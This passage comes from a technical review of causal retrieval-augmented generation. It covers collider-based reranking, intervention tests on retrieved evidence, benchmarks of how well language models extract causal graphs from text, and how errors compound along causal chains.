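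In the hospital example, CoRM-RAG might still do better than CF-RAG. A good model can conclude from the passage with death rates by severity that the drug lowers deaths, even if the user calls the drug dangerous. The overall rates would lead it to the wrong answer every time. A critic trained on such cases would therefore rank the passage with rates by severity first. It would probably rank the passage on who gets the drug low, because the model can't answer from that passage alone, and the user would then get a correct answer without the explanation. The published critic was trained on general factual questions, so nobody knows whether it can rank passages this way. Liu, Yan and colleagues leave multi-step questions to future work.

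### A retrieved document as a collider

A collider is a common effect of two causes. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds when there is smoke or when its battery is low. Smoke and low batteries are unrelated, but if the alarm is sounding and you see no smoke, a low battery becomes much more likely. Looking only at cases where the common effect has occurred creates an association between its causes.

In a paper from August 2026, Liu, Qi and colleagues treat a retrieved document as a collider with two causes: the keywords it shares with the question and its remaining keywords. In their graph, the shared keywords are also a cause of the question, and the remaining keywords also help to produce the ideal answer. The question and the remaining keywords are independent before retrieval, but the graph implies an association between them once the system has retrieved the document, much as the sounding alarm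 links smoke and batteries.

From this they derive a rule for reordering search results:

score(d) = similarity between the question's embedding and the weighted average embedding of d's unshared keywords

A keyword counts as shared if it, or a word close to it in meaning, appears in the question. A document that only repeats the question's words therefore has little left to score and ranks lower.

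The rule came from a real search problem in a collection of 471 files, where a user asked how to assess the security of cross-border data transfer. Similarity search ranked two documents about car data fourth and fifth because they repeat words such as "data" and "security". The national guideline that contains the procedure, whose body text mostly uses other words, ranked sixth. The rule moved it into the top three.

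The researchers then built a small corpus on eight themes, each with one document that contains the answer and two distractors stuffed with the question's keywords. The table shows the average rank of the right document (1 is best) and the nDCG@10 on three public benchmarks. nDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten.

| Method | Constructed corpus, mean rank | SciFact | NFCorpus | ArguAna |
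|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity | 2.88 | 0.642 | 0.317 | 0.398 |
| Trained reranker | 2.63 | 0.716 | 0.337 | 0.470 |
| Unshared keywords | 1.25 | 0.157 | 0.136 | 0.213 |
| Half similarity, half unshared keywords | 1.38 | 0.550 | 0.266 | 0.316 |

The rule does better than plain similarity on the corpus built to contain the problem it solves, but much worse everywhere else. On SciFact, for example, claims restate the findings of the abstracts that support them, so the shared words are the best clue, and the rule discards them. The better result is also less secure than it looks, because the researchers added the check for similar meanings after studying an earlier version's failures on the same themes. That version, which counted only exact matches as shared, averaged 2.63.

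Liu, Qi and colleagues describe their method as a guard against keyword stuffing and recommend testing it on a small set of labelled questions before switching it on. About 30 questions were enough to correctly decide against using it on the public benchmarks at least 95% of the time.

They also describe their use of the graph as "structural and motivational rather than inferential", and state that they estimate no causal effects from data and that the score is not an estimate of one. Even as motivation, the graph is weak. It implies that the question and the unshared keywords are associated among retrieved documents, but not that a closer match indicates a better document. In the alarm example, the association is negative, since seeing smoke makes a low battery less likely.

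On a causal question, the rule could help a passage that explains a mechanism in its own vocabulary rank above passages that repeat the question. But it only reorders what the first search found, so it can't recover the passage on who gets the drug if ordinary RAG misses it. It also can't distinguish a confounder from any other unshared topic.

### Changing the evidence and watching the answer

*CUE-R* (2026) describes a more direct way to test which passages matter. The method removes, replaces or duplicates one retrieved passage at a time and records how the answer changes. This separates passages that mislead the model from those that only repeat information in another passage. It also avoids the main weakness in CoRM-RAG's scoring, because a passage gets no credit for an answer that the model would have given without it.

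*Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) reports a similar test on the passages that a model cites. Removing all of them sharply lowered accuracy, while keeping only the cited passages largely preserved it and sometimes improved it slightly. In that experiment, at least, the citations mostly identified the evidence that the answers depended on.

These are interventions on the model's input, so they can support causal claims about why the model gave an answer, but not about the subject of that answer. In the hospital example, suppose the model has only the overall death rates and answers that the drug raises deaths. If it declines to answer when the passage with those rates is removed, the answer depended on that passage. But the passage reports only an association, and the answer is still wrong.

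## How reliably causal links are extracted from text

CausalRAG, CausalRAG2, HCG-RAG and the systems that check answers against causal chains rely on a language model to identify causes and effects correctly, but their developers did little to test that step. Two experts accepted most of a sample of CausalRAG2's gates, but gates connect whole topics. Nobody audited HCG-RAG's causal links. Studies that compare a model's causal links with graphs drawn by people provide better evidence.

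### Rebuilding a diagram from its paper

Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, built a benchmark called ReCITE from papers that contain a causal loop diagram, a drawing of variables and the causal arrows between them, which can form feedback loops. They found 646 candidates from two open-access publishers and kept 292 that had a single readable causal diagram. The diagrams average 25 variables and 37 arrows, and the texts average about 40,000 characters.

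Students wrote each diagram as a list of arrows. A second person repeated this for 37 of the diagrams, which contained 879 arrows, missing 22 arrows and adding 5, so copying errors are rare. Language models then cleaned the text and deleted passages that describe the diagram itself, such as a table of its links. Each model under test received the cleaned text and the number of variables to use, and returned a list of arrows.

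An LLM judge, DeepSeek v3.2, scored the arrows. Under the lenient rule, an arrow counts toward precision if either the diagram or the text supports it, and recall gives more weight to the diagram's most important arrows. Under the strict rule, only matches with the diagram count. The headline F1 uses the lenient rule and covers both variables and arrows. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Headline F1 | Arrow precision, lenient | Arrow recall, lenient | Arrow precision, strict | Arrow recall, strict | Arrow F1, strict |
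|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.853 | 0.305 | 0.350 | 0.283 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.510 | 0.804 | 0.309 | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.253 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.501 | 0.865 | 0.281 | 0.317 | 0.266 | 0.275 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.460 | 0.773 | 0.231 | 0.277 | 0.217 | 0.226 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.386 | 0.686 | 0.180 | 0.228 | 0.170 | 0.173 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.295 | 0.615 | 0.111 | 0.188 | 0.105 | 0.111 |

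Most of what the best models wrote had some basis in the text, but they found less than a third of what was in the authors' diagrams. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones now exist. The task is also partly impossible, because on average 12% of a diagram's variables don't appear in the text. The headline F1 score was about half as high for the texts that mention the fewest of their diagram's variables as for those that mention the most.

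Giving Claude Opus 4.5 the names of all the variables raised its F1 for exactly matched arrows from 0.297 to 0.551. Choosing the same variables as the author therefore accounts for much of the difficulty, which supports designs like HCG-RAG's that settle the kinds of variable first. Saklad and colleagues instead conclude that causal reasoning is the main difficulty, because they compare the 0.551 with Claude's score of 0.535 without the names. That comparison is less close, since the 0.535 also counts variables and gives partial credit. Even with the names, about four in ten of Claude's arrows were not in the diagram.

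### Why reversed arrows are rare

In Saklad and colleagues' study, models reversed between 2% and 5% of the arrows that matched the diagram, which is a low share. The paper reports at most 1.1%, but its error breakdown shows that this is a share of all the arrows a model wrote.

At its strict averages, Claude Opus 4.5 would write about 30 arrows for a diagram that has 37. About 10 would match the diagram, so it would miss about 27. On average, fewer than one of the 30 would point the wrong way. Few of the 20 unmatched arrows would lack any basis in the text, since the judge found some support for 88% of everything Claude wrote. Most of the 20 would be links that the text suggests but the author left out of the diagram.

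Reversals are rare partly because a model can only reverse a link after it has found the right two variables, and finding them is harder than getting the direction right. In a graph with 25 variables, only about 37 of the 300 possible pairs have an arrow. Once a model has picked rainfall and grain output, for example, the direction is obvious.

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, so false arrows multiply in large graphs. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested models on well-known graphs without any source text. Qwen3-32B reached an F1 of 0.842 on a small graph about lung disease but never exceeded 0.057 on a much larger one, munin1. With one prompt it found half of munin1's true arrows, but only 2% of the arrows it proposed were right.

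### Retrieval and the cerebral palsy graphs

In the cerebral palsy study, Batool and colleagues gave the model the variables and let it search the research literature. They checked its answers against two graphs from earlier studies.

The metabolic power graph comes from *Causal modelling demonstrates metabolic power is largely affected by gait kinematics* (Gill, Steele and colleagues, 2023). Metabolic power is the energy a child uses per second to walk, beyond that used at rest. The other ten variables are the child's gait pattern, two measures of motor control, strength, spasticity (abnormal muscle tightness), walking speed, age, height, mass and sex. Gill and colleagues drew the arrows from their knowledge of the condition, then tested them on data from 2,157 children. The graph implies that some variables are unrelated once others are held fixed, and the data matched this closely enough.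 But this test can only check the missing arrows, and the graph has arrows between 30 of its 55 pairs of variables, so the data support the graph without proving it.

The gait graph in *Causal Effects of Motor Control on Gait Kinematics After Orthopedic Surgery* (Steele and Schwartz, 2022) has 8 variables and 16 arrows. The variables include age, past surgery, impairments before the operation, the operation and the resulting change in gait. The data covered 110 children, half of whom had the surgery.

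Batool and colleagues excluded both source papers from the collection. For every pair of variables, the system searched the literature using the variables' names and short descriptions. It used two text-based pipelines, ordinary RAG and RAPTOR, and two graph-based ones, HippoRAG2 and LightRAG. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then read what each pipeline returned and chose a causal direction, or answered that there was no direct link or that it was unsure. The system combined the directed links into a graph.

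The counts in this table are calculated from the published precision and recall. The last row was calculated for comparison and was not part of the study.

| Method | Metabolic power: correct arrows / arrows proposed | F1 | Gait: correct arrows / arrows proposed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 17 / 32 | 0.548 | 15 / 26 | 0.714 |
| Ordinary RAG | 16 / 22 | 0.615 | 8 / 17 | 0.484 |
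| RAPTOR | 29 / 40 | 0.828 | 13 / 26 | 0.619 |
| HippoRAG2 | 25 / 33 | 0.793 | 11 / 20 | 0.611 |
| LightRAG | 28 / 41 | 0.788 | 13 / 25 | 0.634 |
| An arrow for every pair, in the right direction | 30 / 55 | 0.706 | 16 / 28 | 0.727 |

On metabolic power, RAPTOR, HippoRAG2 and LightRAG all beat the yardstick, so the retrieved papers helped the model tell linked pairs from unlinked ones. Ordinary RAG missed almost half of the causal links and fell below the yardstick. The gain from retrieval also depends on which model is the baseline, since Qwen3-14B scored 0.666 without any papers, higher than both DeepSeek alone and ordinary RAG.

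On gait, the model scored highest without retrieval, but that score means little because the model proposed an arrow for 26 of the 28 pairs, and more than half of all pairs have one. No method in the table scores higher than drawing every arrow. Retrieval made the model somewhat more selective, but the arrows it kept were no more likely to be right. Some of the gait variables, such as the change in impairments after surgery, are specific to the original study, so the literature may contain little about them.

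The four retrieval methods proposed 81 wrong arrows across the two graphs. The published error counts imply that only 7 of these were true links pointing the wrong way, and that the other 74 joined variables with no arrow between them in the expert graph.

Retrieving more text did not reliably help. Batool and colleagues gave ordinary RAG and HippoRAG2 between 5 and 30 passages. On metabolic power, ordinary RAG did best with 20 passages and got worse with 30. HippoRAG2 found no more of the true causal links when given more than 10 passages. They leave open whether the remaining errors come from misunderstood variables, misleading evidence or confusion between direct and indirect effects.

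### An earlier method that lets papers vote

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Graph Discovery with Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, combined a language model with the literature in a system called LACR. They doubted that a model could answer "Does A cause B?" directly, so LACR asks it simpler questions about association. For each pair of variables, LACR downloads up to ten papers. GPT-4o judges from each paper whether the two variables are unrelated, related only through other variables in the graph, or still related when those others are held fixed. A paper counts as a vote for a link only in the last case, and the model's own knowledge counts as one more vote. If the votes in favour outnumber those against, LACR keeps the link and asks the model for its direction.

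The results were mixed, as they were for cerebral palsy. On a network of eight variables about lung disease, GPT-4o found all eight links from memory and added no false ones. With papers, it still found all eight but added six false ones, which lowered F1 from 1 to 0.727. On a heart disease network, papers raised F1 from 0.625 to 0.706. On a network of proteins, they made almost no difference. Direction was again easier to get right, and every correct link pointed the right way on the two networks where the researchers checked.

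The researchers argue that the lung disease network is out of date, because the papers report a link between smoking and tuberculosis that the network lacks. They added this link and one other, and the score with papers rose to 0.833, still below the 0.889 from memory. This correction favors the system, because it relies on evidence the system itself found. LACR also assumes that the variables have no common causes outside the list, but poverty, for example, could increase both smoking and tuberculosis. Smoking may well increase the risk of tuberculosis, but an association that remains after adjusting for the other six variables doesn't establish that.

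### Where wrong links come from

A model may extract a causal link from text that reports only a correlation. Children with cerebral palsy often use less energy to walk after treatment for spasticity. Gill and colleagues think this is probably because the children are older by then, and they cite several studies in which reducing spasticity did not meaningfully reduce energy use. A model that reads only a before-and-after study could easily extract a causal link from the treatment to lower energy use.

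Steele and Schwartz describe a similar case from their own work. They had repeatedly found that children with better motor control walked better after treatment. When they analyzed the data with a causal graph, they found that motor control strongly affected how the children walked before surgery but had little effect on how much their walking changed. An extractor run on the earlier papers could produce the false claim that motor control determines how much surgery helps.

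**The extractor misreads the text.** One ReCITE paper, about farming households in China's Qinba Mountains, describes land and climate as basic conditions for farming. Its diagram has arrows from rainfall, sunshine and arable land to grain output. DeepSeek R1 mentioned rainfall in its reasoning but left both rainfall and sunshine out of its graph. It connected arable land to cash crops instead of grain, and added an arrow from flexible loans to cash crops. An economist who read the same text found all three causes but connected them to total household income, a broader outcome that replaces the diagram's separate steps of grain output and county GDP.

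Models' measured accuracy depends on how strictly their answers must match the reference answers. In one test in *PubMedCausal* (2026), which is about causal statements in biomedical text, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored an F1 of 0.08 when cause-effect pairs had to match exactly and 0.60 when a similar meaning was enough.

**Two correct causal links can form a false chain if they hold under different conditions.** Suppose one paper finds that a drug makes children drowsy, and another finds that drowsiness causes falls in people over 80. A graph that combines them contains the chain drug → drowsiness → falls. If the drug doesn't make older people drowsy and drowsy children rarely fall, the chain is false for both groups. *ReCo* (2022) calls this problem "scene drift". *Com²* (2025), a benchmark of everyday causal reasoning, tests for both this and a "threshold effect",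 in which the first link's effect is too weak to trigger the second link. For example, the drug might make adults slightly drowsy when only severe drowsiness causes falls.

Systems that merge every mention of a concept into one node, as GraphRAG does, create such chains automatically, because the node "drowsiness" doesn't record who was drowsy or how badly. ReCo instead adds variables for the conditions and strength of each link, and uses contradictions between these variables to judge whether the chain is reliable.

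### How errors build up along a chain

If each link is correct with probability p and the errors are independent, a chain of n links is entirely correct with probability pⁿ. The table shows this probability for p = 90% and for p = 72.5%, which was RAPTOR's accuracy on metabolic power (29 of 40 links correct).

| Links in the chain | Each link 90% reliable | Each link 72.5% reliable |
|---|---|---|
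| 1 | 90% | 73% |
| 2 | 81% | 53% |
| 3 | 73% | 38% |
| 4 | 66% | 28% |
| 5 | 59% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 4% |

HCG-RAG follows up to four causal links from each starting variable. If each link were 90% reliable, about a third of four-link chains would contain at least one false link. HCG-RAG tolerates false links better than CausalRAG does because HCG-RAG's answering model reads only passages.

Errors are probably not independent, since one bad paper can supply several links. A chain of four links would be right 90% of the time if errors always occurred together and 60% of the time if they never did. The calculation also doesn't account for scene drift, which can break a chain whose links are all correct, so the real figures could be lower.

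### A link can be faithful to its passage and false

Extraction tests mostly measure whether a link matches what somebody wrote or drew, not whether the link is true. The invented hospital, where the drug lowers deaths but doctors give it mainly to severe cases, shows the difference.

| What the passage states | Extracted link | Faithful to the passage? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug raised the death rate from 8% to 12.5%. | Drug → more deaths | Yes | No |
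| 12.5% of treated patients died, against 8% of untreated patients. | Drug → more deaths | No | No |
| 12.5% of treated patients died, against 8% of untreated patients. | Drug → fewer deaths | No | Yes |
| Among patients of equal severity, the drug prevented deaths. | Drug → fewer deaths | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the extractor correctly captured what the text says, and the mistake is the author's. ReCITE's lenient rule would give that link full credit. A better extractor would fix the error in the second row but not the one in the first. Accuracy against the facts is also a poor test of reading, as the third row shows, because the link may have come from the model's training rather than the passage.

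Collecting more papers doesn't necessarily make an extracted link more reliable. Zhang and colleagues justify LACR's voting with the principle that a majority of independent, better-than-chance judges becomes more reliable as their number grows. But if ten hospitals all give the drug mainly to their sickest patients, ten papers may report higher death rates among treated patients. If all ten papers attribute this to the drug, the majority is wrong, and each new paper like them makes the false link seem better supported.

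Expert graphs are also claims that could be wrong. Gill and colleagues assume that their graph is right and estimate that spasticity affects energy use about as much as motor control does. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the studies they cite in which reducing spasticity barely helped. A model that omitted the arrow from spasticity to energy use because of those studies would lose a point on the benchmark.

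Causal-Counterfactual RAG already stores a reference to the source of each link. A causal graph would be easier to trust if each link also recorded which patients it applies to and what kind of comparison supports it. In the hospital example, if the link from the drug to more deaths were labeled "overall death rates, not adjusted for severity," the answering model could check for a confounder before repeating the claim.
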